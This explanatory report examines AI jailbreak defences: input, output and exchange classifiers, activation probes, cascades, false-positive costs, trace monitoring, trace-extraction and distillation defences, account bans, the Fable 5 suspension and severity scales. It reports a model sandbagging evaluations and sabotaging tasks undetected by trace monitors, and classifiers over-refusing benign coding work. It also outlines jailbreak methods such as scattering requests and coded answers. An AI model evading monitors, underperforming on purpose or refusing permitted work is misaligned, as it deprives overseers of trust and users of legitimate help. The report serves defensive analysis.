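The often-quoted 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase was larger on questions about chemistry. The 0.38-point figure is for a system that guards against only one type of weapon. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

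Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from the contest. The ASR was about 16% against a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The sample makes the classifiers look more effective than they are, because contestants had written the prompts against a similar system and most of the prompts had failed. All four rates are low partly because many contestants had reworded their questions until the questions were nearly harmless.

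### Judging the answer beside the question

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering its pieces through a longer text. They could also get the model to answer in coded language, which the output classifier could miss because it didn't have the question for context.

These attacks make the model perform worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. An attacker would get many wrong answers, but the gap between the two results suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

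The researchers' main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They paid people to attack four systems and compared the results. They counted a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it answered more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Overhead (old system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
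|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 in the last row of the overhead column means 3.5% of the old system's overhead, not 3.5% of the model's compute. If the old overhead was close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one would be about 0.8% of the cost of running the model. A company that spent $100 million a year running its model would then pay under $1 million a year for the new classifiers, compared with nearly $24 million for the old ones.

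There is much stronger evidence for the savings than for the gain in security. The last system had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but that rate is based on one discovery in 198,000 attempts. A system as weak as the old one would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average over that many attempts, with a 12% chance of one or none. The questions, the payments and the guarded model also changed between tests.

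No one found a universal jailbreak for the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. This is encouraging, but the paid attackers also hadn't found one for the system that runs a cheap check before an expensive one. Experts outside the programme found one for that system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Why a cascade is so cheap

In a cascade, a cheap check reads everything and passes only the suspicious part to an expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one c₂, and a share e of the traffic goes on to it, the average cost is

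cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Suppose a light check runs on all traffic and uses 1% as much compute as the model, then sends 5% of traffic to a heavier check that uses 25%. Together, the checks use an average of 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%. Running the heavier check on all traffic would use 25%, about 11 times as much.

The lightweight check can be set to flag traffic liberally, because a false alarm there uses some compute but doesn't refuse anybody. However, anything it lets through never reaches the heavier check. If the lightweight check catches 98% of attacks and the heavier one catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. The average cost also depends on how people behave, and would rise to 6% if 20% of the traffic in the illustration looked suspicious.

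Anthropic's figures fit the formula well. In the system with two classifiers, the first cost a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the second classifier's cost as 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that, so making the second more efficient would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first with a probe that costs almost nothing to run and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This cut the total to about 0.055, which matches the roughly eightfold saving they report.

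A probe takes little compute to run because it uses activations that the model already computes, multiplying them by learned weights and adding up the results. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token, and a harmful conversation usually starts innocently. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to treat innocent openings as half guilty. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at token t by

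w_t = exp(z_t ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z ÷ τ)

where z is the probe's score, smoothed over 16 tokens, and τ sets how strongly the high scores dominate. With τ = 1, a token that scores −2 and another that scores 3 would get 0.7% and 99.3% of the weight between them. The probe can then leave the innocent opening alone and learn from the part where the harm appears. Smoothing keeps one odd token from stopping a whole answer.

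On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the attack success rate against the best probe was around 1.4%, nearly as low as against a classifier made from Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers, because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. For suspicious conversations, the final system weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

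A probe works only for the model whose activations it learned to read, so each new model needs its own.

### Ten innocent people for every attacker

Because attacks are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter flags are harmless. For example, if 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 11 flagged requests is harmful.

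The next table changes only the false-positive rate. The top and bottom rows use the refusal figures for Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 systems and count each of those refusals as a false positive.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16.0% |

Cunningham and colleagues got the 0.05% from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 over the month ending 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, in which the system scored conversations without blocking them.

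False alarms affect some users more than others. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did, so a working biologist might encounter a false alarm every week while most people never notice one. An average over all traffic hides this difference, and companies seldom publish the rate for the professions most affected.

When most flags are mistakes, refusing every flagged prompt is harsh. A company can instead fall back to a weaker model, as OpenAI does when it lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable one. Innocent users then still get an answer. The weaker model presumably knows less about the dangerous subject, but it may also be easier to jailbreak, so fallback makes sense only if that model couldn't do serious harm even without its refusals. Fallback also doesn't stop the five harmful requests that the filter missed.

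According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Other users avoid these extra refusals. But if the flags are no more reliable than in the illustration, most of the people who get the stricter model have done nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses a cascade for GPT-5.6, according to NeuralTrust, a security company. In every conversation, a fast classifier checks for biological or cyber topics and passes anything it flags to a "safety reasoner", a reasoning model trained to apply a written policy. Separate classifiers monitor the activations of the two larger models, Sol and Terra. If they suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer while another check determines whether to continue. The user notices a delay only in those cases.

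The fast classifier screens for topics, while Anthropic's probe detects signs of an attack. An unusual jailbreak is less likely to fool a topic screen, but the screen also sends every legitimate question about viruses to the expensive check.

A safety reasoner is slower and costs more to run than an ordinary classifier, as OpenAI acknowledged in its October 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of its safety reasoner. OpenAI wrote that it uses small classifiers to choose what the reasoner reads, and sometimes runs the reasoner in the background while the user sees the answer. Background checking removes the delay, but harmful text may reach the user before the check finishes.

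In return, OpenAI can change the rules quickly. A developer has to retrain a trained classifier or add another one to change what is blocked, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, while a reasoner can follow a new policy as soon as it is written. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a large compute budget to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the model. The compute overhead and over-refusal rate may therefore be highest in a model's first weeks. OpenAI still considers a specially trained classifier more accurate for complex risks, though.

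In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company has since begun to monitor most internal and external uses of its models. For customers of GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every task in which the model uses tools. OpenAI says this comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure, so outsiders cannot compare it with the cost of Anthropic's classifiers.

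### Can a monitor trust the thinking trace?

Monitoring a model's reasoning trace is used mainly to detect misbehaviour by the model itself, such as exceeding its authority, rather than jailbreaks. It could also help against jailbreaks, because a jailbroken agent may write down what it is about to do. A monitor could then stop the agent before it acts, while an output classifier might catch it too late.

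Reading traces for signs of a jailbreak is tricky because a trace will naturally mention the danger while the model works out whether to refuse. Zhou and colleagues found that R1's traces were unsafe more often than its answers. A monitor that reacted to every dangerous phrase would interrupt many conversations that were about to end in a refusal anyway, and some harmless ones in which the trace was only checking for risk.

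The trace may also omit the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it found no messages concealed in innocent-looking text. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's own intentions, but much less so about jailbreaks, because an attacker can also tell a model to hide.

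One cause may be a technique that, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports, improved Astra's performance but also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading trace monitors in some of OpenAI's tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that trace monitoring "has or will soon have little value where it matters", but accepts that monitors can for now still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to the model's actions as well as its trace. Actions are harder to disguise than words, so a company that can't afford to monitor both would probably do better to monitor actions.

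### Keeping the trace away from users

Reasoning models need one guardrail that chat models don't, which is protection for the reasoning trace, since it can be worth stealing. OpenAI hides the full trace and shows users a summary. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) highlights research in which attackers recovered hidden traces from several companies' models. Some traces contained hazardous information even though the visible answer had refused the request.

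OpenAI's greater concern is distillation. A competitor who trains a model on stolen traces may copy the ability without the safeguards. The company set out its defences in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a report on a Japanese news site, describes them in detail:

- OpenAI trains the model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its trace, using attacks that worked in the past.
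- An input classifier looks for such attempts, and an output classifier looks for leaks. The output classifier also reads what the model sends to outside tools, where a trace could slip out unseen.
- The service ties each trace to the conversation that produced it. If somebody edits an earlier message, it discards the traces that came after.
- Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the traces of newer ones.

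OpenAI tested the result with six attacker models, which adapted to the replies and knew only what an outside user could know.

| Share of extraction attacks that succeeded | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| Trace from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Trace from the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and the defences, so they don't show which of the four measures caused the difference in results. OpenAI has begun applying some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would separate the effect of the defences from that of the model.

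How much protection a 0.2% success rate gives depends on what the attacker wants. Training a competing model takes many traces. Of 16,000 attacks, about 32 would succeed at the new rate, compared with 8,640 at the old rate of 54%. An attacker who wanted only one dangerous trace would have an even chance of getting it after about 350 attacks, if the attacks were independent.

### Does hiding the trace stop people copying the model?

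OpenAI tested whether a student model learns more from full traces than from summaries. It had an Astra-class model do programming and defensive security work, then trained one copy of the student on the summaries and another on the full traces. Both copies also received a little reinforcement learning afterward. The scores below are percentages on two cybersecurity tests.

| Test and conditions | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
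|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench, after, with little thinking allowed | 18.0 | 13.6 |

Full traces clearly helped when the students could think at length, but the order reversed on ExploitBench when they couldn't. The student trained on summaries also learned a good deal, and reinforcement learning closed about a third of the gap on SEC-bench Pro.

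Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually judge defences against distillation straight after the distillation step, although a real competitor would go on training the model. In their experiments, training on data that anyone could easily get from existing services, followed by reinforcement learning, improved reasoning as much as stolen full traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough to reconstruct an approximate trace.

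OpenAI's results don't fully agree, since a gap remained after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only a little of it, and a determined competitor would use more. Hiding traces probably makes copying slower and more expensive without preventing it. The case for hiding dangerous details in a trace that led to a refusal is stronger, because a summary can leave them out.

### What users lose

The protection also creates problems for legitimate developers. Many programs shorten or edit long conversations to save money, but with GPT-6.2 this makes the service discard the later traces. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which takes more tokens and time and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without editing it, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI has not published how often its defences block legitimate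 requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The company puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. It also acknowledges that some developers had to change their software and that customers pay for blocked requests.

A deeper objection is that hiding reasoning traces deprives users of a way to check the model. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, notes that users pay for these tokens and need them to follow an agent through a long task. The trace is not always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that something is going wrong. Without it, a business may not find out that an agent has ignored instructions until the agent has deleted something.

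OpenAI's monitoring partly addresses this, because the company can read reasoning traces that its customers can't. But OpenAI looks for serious misbehaviour and doesn't know what each customer told its agent to leave alone. It would not notice a problem if an agent tidied the wrong folder in a sensible way. Customers also have to trust this monitoring without being able to test it.

O'Shei's argument gets weaker as traces become less informative. If GPT-6 Astra's traces tend to omit incriminating details, a customer with full access would miss them too. Neither customers nor OpenAI should therefore rely on traces alone, but that is a poor reason to withhold them from a business that has nothing better. A developer could offer full traces to customers it has vetted, much as companies already do with their strongest models. Those customers would still have to keep the traces secure.

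### Closing accounts

Account enforcement is the slowest layer, and the only one that deals with the attacker instead of the message. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators spot suspicious activity and work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who it was. They then ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the other defences.

Repeated flags across many conversations are much better evidence of misuse than one flag. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random. An innocent user who sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. But a biologist whose harmless work always looks suspicious would still collect flags quickly, so somebody has to read the conversations before closing the account.

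Attackers respond by spreading their requests across many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. In the campaign that OpenAI described in September, more than 4,000 users tried to extract traces with 16,000 requests over two days in July, an average of no more than four each. A per-account limit low enough to catch that campaign would also have locked out ordinary customers.

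OpenAI looks for links between accounts and closes whole groups at once. It now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and shares what it learns with other AI companies because a single company sees only part of a large campaign. According to a September 2026 joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, the campaigns deliberately use several providers, cloud services and resellers, and switch automatically to another route when one is blocked. Some resellers also remove the information that would identify the user. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required businesses to pass a review before reselling direct access to its models.

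## How are weaknesses repaired after release?

Closing accounts does little against a jailbreak that other people can copy, so the developer also has to fix the weakness. For a hosted model, one fix applies to every user at once, and the developer can often retrain a classifier without changing the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic needed less than three weeks to repair a weakness in Claude Fable 5 and get the model back online, though the new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Open-weight models are much harder to repair, because the developer can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

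### From report to repair

The Fable 5 case provides most of the known times for the steps of a repair, mainly through Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Step | What the developer does | Time, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Report or detection | Learns of the jailbreak from a researcher or from its own monitoring | Fable 5: at most three days after release |
| Reproduction and severity | Repeats the attack, tries it on other models and works out what an attacker could gain | Fable 5: about two weeks |
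| Repair | Retrains a classifier or the model | Fable 5: at most 18 days, alongside the review |
| Test for side effects | Counts the harmless requests that the repair would block | A month of real traffic, for the classifiers Anthropic described in January 2026 |
| Release | Moves users to the repaired service | Fable 5: one day after the government's approval |
| Monitoring | Looks for variants that still work | Continuous |

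Finding a jailbreak can take only hours. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also took only hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in a single exchange, and within days it extended it to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so the institute's must have worked on a narrower range of requests.

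Training is probably one of the quicker parts of a repair. Academic researchers have retrained small reasoning models in an hour or less, and OpenAI's safety reasoner can apply a new written policy without retraining. It takes longer to agree on what the attack shows, collect enough examples of it and check that the repair doesn't block ordinary work. To save time, a developer can run a new classifier on stored conversations instead of waiting for new ones. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers.

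Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks in general takes months. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's testing, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though the institute still broke every system it tested. Davies attributed the gains to engineering work rather than to more intelligent models. Differences in the models' capabilities accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance (R² = 0.097).

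Repairs also can't start until a report of the weakness reaches someone who can fix it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a concrete way to report jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Google relies on feedback buttons and a legal form, neither of which has room to describe the method. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

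Google says it does not run a disclosure programme because such repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, since a developer can quickly add a filter for a known attack but may take much longer to remove the weakness that made the attack possible.

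Companies also set their own deadlines and don't promise to act on a report. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which gets no such promise even though it tests models for several leading developers before release. The two suspect that fear of lawsuits makes this worse, since a written record of a known danger could be used against the company in a later lawsuit. They propose an independent clearing house that would publish how long each repair took. Without such figures, nobody outside the companies can say whether Fable 5's three weeks were fast or slow. That case is also unusual because the government was involved.

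The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *FMF Information-Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement by members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks. The agreement matters because the bounty programmes' confidentiality terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may report the same jailbreak to a second company. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated repairs to ordinary software since 1988.

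### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Amazon researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Their report reached the US government within three days.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that day. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that a US official confirmed the order. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

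The government did not publish a detailed case. Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence company, reports that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security, and that the White House worried about China's access to the model. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, but the two products share one model, so a broad enough bypass of Fable 5's safeguards would give an outsider something close to Mythos 5.

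The administration said the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. By this account, officials objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the weakness, and a faster repair might have avoided the suspension.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a recall. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

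On 30 June the company gave a slightly more serious account, saying that in one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

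This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples would have given an attacker nothing new. It also weakens the reported concern about China, at least for these examples, since Moonshot is a Chinese company. But it is weaker evidence about what the technique could find in other code. The same prompt might find more difficult flaws in another codebase, where Fable 5 could use abilities that Haiku lacks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its announcement describes no test on harder code that would rule out this possibility.

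The exploit demonstration also doesn't fit well with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses it expects Fable 5's safeguards to block. A weaker model could have produced this particular demonstration, but the safeguards still let through something they were supposed to catch.

Anthropic also objected, more broadly, that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is plausible if every model has at least one narrow jailbreak, as Davies's results suggest. This is a reason to measure how serious a jailbreak is, but it doesn't justify ruling out recalls. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set out in law.

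The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The Center for AI Safety reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on future releases.

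### What the new classifier fixed, and what it cost

Anthropic trained a better classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report and left the model unchanged. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the answers in the few cases that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

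Even with a block rate of 99%, somebody who made 69 independent attempts would have an even chance of at least one success. That rate also covers only the reported technique. A small change to an attack can sometimes defeat a filter trained on the original, so CNAS wants the government to also reproduce variants when it assesses a jailbreak.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful outside support, but it doesn't show how much the repair improved the safeguards, because Anthropic gave no success rates from the tests and the same praise applied to safeguards that Amazon had already bypassed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5's safeguards held against FAR.AI's collection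 of common attacks in a separate test in July.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained before the change that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

These mistakes are partly deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this extra zone a safety margin, and had already made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company divides cybersecurity requests into four groups:

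- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, offer far more to attackers than to defenders.
- High-risk uses, such as breaking into a system to test its security, are part of many professionals' work, but the classifiers block them because Anthropic can't yet tell who is asking.
- Low-risk uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but still blocks a large fraction.
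- Benign uses include debugging, installing updates and fixing known flaws. Anthropic doesn't intend to block them.

A wide margin makes a jailbreak less useful, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may get only low-risk help. Anthropic believes all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by 30 June were of this minor kind. But the repair also blocked some debugging, which the company lists as a benign use.

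A small increase in the false-positive rate can affect many people. If a coding service handled ten million harmless requests a day, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would interrupt 10,000 more of them. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier to reduce these mistakes, but its announcement did not say how much the rate had risen, so it gives outsiders no baseline for judging whether the company kept that promise.

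### How serious is a jailbreak?

The government and Anthropic had no common scale for settling their disagreement. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). CNAS had proposed a scheme for the US government a few days earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline. Each scheme has four axes, and the two sets only partly overlap.

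| What the assessor judges | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many different tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How little effort and skill turning it into an attack requires | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily others can get hold of it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
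| Whether it works in long conversations and agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

Anthropic's draft omits depth, which is a significant gap. A jailbreak that works for one reply may give an attacker a fragment of code, while one that works on an agent could let the attacker have the agent carry out a whole operation. The draft's breadth axis would capture some of this difference, because an agent completes more steps, but not all of it.

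To rate a jailbreak on Anthropic's scale, an assessor scores it on each axis and adds up the scores. Write G for capability gain, B for breadth, E for ease of weaponization and D for discoverability. The rule is then

if G = 0, the level is CJS-0; otherwise, the level depends on G + B + E + D

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so adding scores works somewhat like multiplying the underlying dangers. If one point meant three times as much danger, two points would mean nine times as much. Zero needs a special rule because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should have no severity, however easy it is to use, but adding a zero to three high scores would still give a high total.

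In a hypothetical case, someone posts a prompt on a public forum that gets a model to report security flaws in the software of small online shops. The prompt works on the first attempt and for many kinds of flaw, but only for a single reply, and free scanning tools already find the same flaws.

| Axis | Assessment of the invented jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free tools find the same flaws |
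| Breadth | High, because it works on many kinds of flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | High, because it works at the first attempt |
| Discoverability | Full score, because the prompt is public |
| Result | CJS-0, because scoring stops at a capability gain of zero |

If the same prompt also found flaws in widely used payment software that no other tool could find, its capability gain would no longer be zero. The three high scores would then count, and the level could rise steeply. The total sets the minimum level, which assessors may raise, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak.

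CNAS gives no formula. Its assessors would note that the original prompt is public and works across one domain, but provides only what people can already get. They would then have to decide how much each fact matters. This approach is more flexible, but two agencies could easily reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

A severity level on Anthropic's scale can also fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered the flaw then would have given attackers something new, but a model that finds it today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner detects it.

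The rule makes practical sense, but the score depends heavily on the choice of comparison. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably rate CJS-0, since every model tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. An assessor who considered what the technique might find in other code could reasonably score it higher. Poorly protected models also lower the score. If an attacker can easily jailbreak a rival's model to get the same help, Anthropic could count that help as already available, and the rival could say the same about Anthropic's model. The final standard should therefore state whether a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool.

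It also matters who scores severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's draft, but point out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack, which gives them a reason to understate severity. They want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and companies to publish how often they overrule that expert.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system of its own. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it with CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The forum's framework grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Reports would be easier to compare if competing companies agreed on a rating system, but a rating alone doesn't oblige anyone to repair a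 weakness by a deadline. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid or banks. CNAS wants the government to match its response to a jailbreak's severity, with options ranging from a simple patch to identity checks and, for the worst cases, ending public access.

### When nobody can recall the copies

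Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because everyone used it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. DeepSeek could not do this with R1. It could publish a safer version, but existing copies would not change. A new version also may not fix an old weakness. For example, a jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked on V4-Pro.

Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The lack of filters on open-weight models probably explains part of that gap. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can add some of the missing protection.

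| What a host can add | How it protects the host's customers | How somebody with their own copy avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Trains the model to refuse more harmful requests | Uses the original weights, or retrains the safer version |
| Guard model | Checks requests and answers with a separate classifier | Doesn't run the classifier |
| System prompt | Puts a safety policy before each conversation | Deletes or replaces the prompt |

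Anyone hosting the original R1 has a lot to fix. *FORTRESS* (2025) tested models with expert-written attacks on national security and public safety, and paired each attack with a similar harmless request. One pair covers how to make a nerve agent and how to make aspirin. R1 had a risk score of 78.05 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of only 0.06. Because it often gave dangerous help but almost never refused a harmless request, a host could accept a few more mistaken refusals in return for much better safety.

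Retraining has already reduced successful jailbreaks in smaller models distilled from R1. In separate studies of the 8-billion-parameter version, AltTrain cut successful attacks using WildJailbreak prompts by about 77%, and Self-ReSET cut them by about 89%. AltTrain's smaller training set also made the model refuse more harmless requests than many hosts would accept, but Self-ReSET did not.

It is uncertain how well these results apply to the full R1. It has 671 billion parameters, more than 80 times as many as the model in those tests, so a host would need far more hardware to retrain it. The host would also have to check more than mathematics and coding scores, because customers may use the model for other tasks, such as translation and legal work.

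A guard model is easier to add because the host doesn't have to change R1. The host can update the guard when a new jailbreak appears, much as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and can keep using the guard if it later replaces R1. Since the host has R1's weights, it can also train a probe on the model's activations, though it would probably need a new probe after any fine-tuning.

A system prompt is the cheapest of these additions and probably the weakest for R1. A reminder of xAI's safety policy worked well on Grok 4 Fast, but instructions planted in a user's message often overrode R1's real instructions, and an attacker could try to override a safety policy the same way.

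None of these additions restricts people who run the model themselves. Safety fine-tuning takes the most work to undo, but they usually don't need to undo it, because they can still download the original R1 without the added protection.

This makes the average success rate a poor guide to the remaining danger. Self-ReSET cut the small R1 model's attack success rate from 51.2% to 5.4%. If 90% of users switched to the retrained version and 10% kept the original, the average rate across users would fall to about 10%. But an attacker would choose the original and still succeed 51.2% of the time.

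Retraining a released model is still worthwhile for a company that hosts it. Retraining protects customers who never chose the model's settings, such as teenagers using a homework app, and stops casual misuse through the company's service. To protect against people who run their own copies, the developer has to act before publishing the weights. It could first offer the model only as a hosted service, collect the jailbreaks users find, and train the model to resist them. The downloadable version would then have fewer known weaknesses, although a determined user could still train its refusals away.
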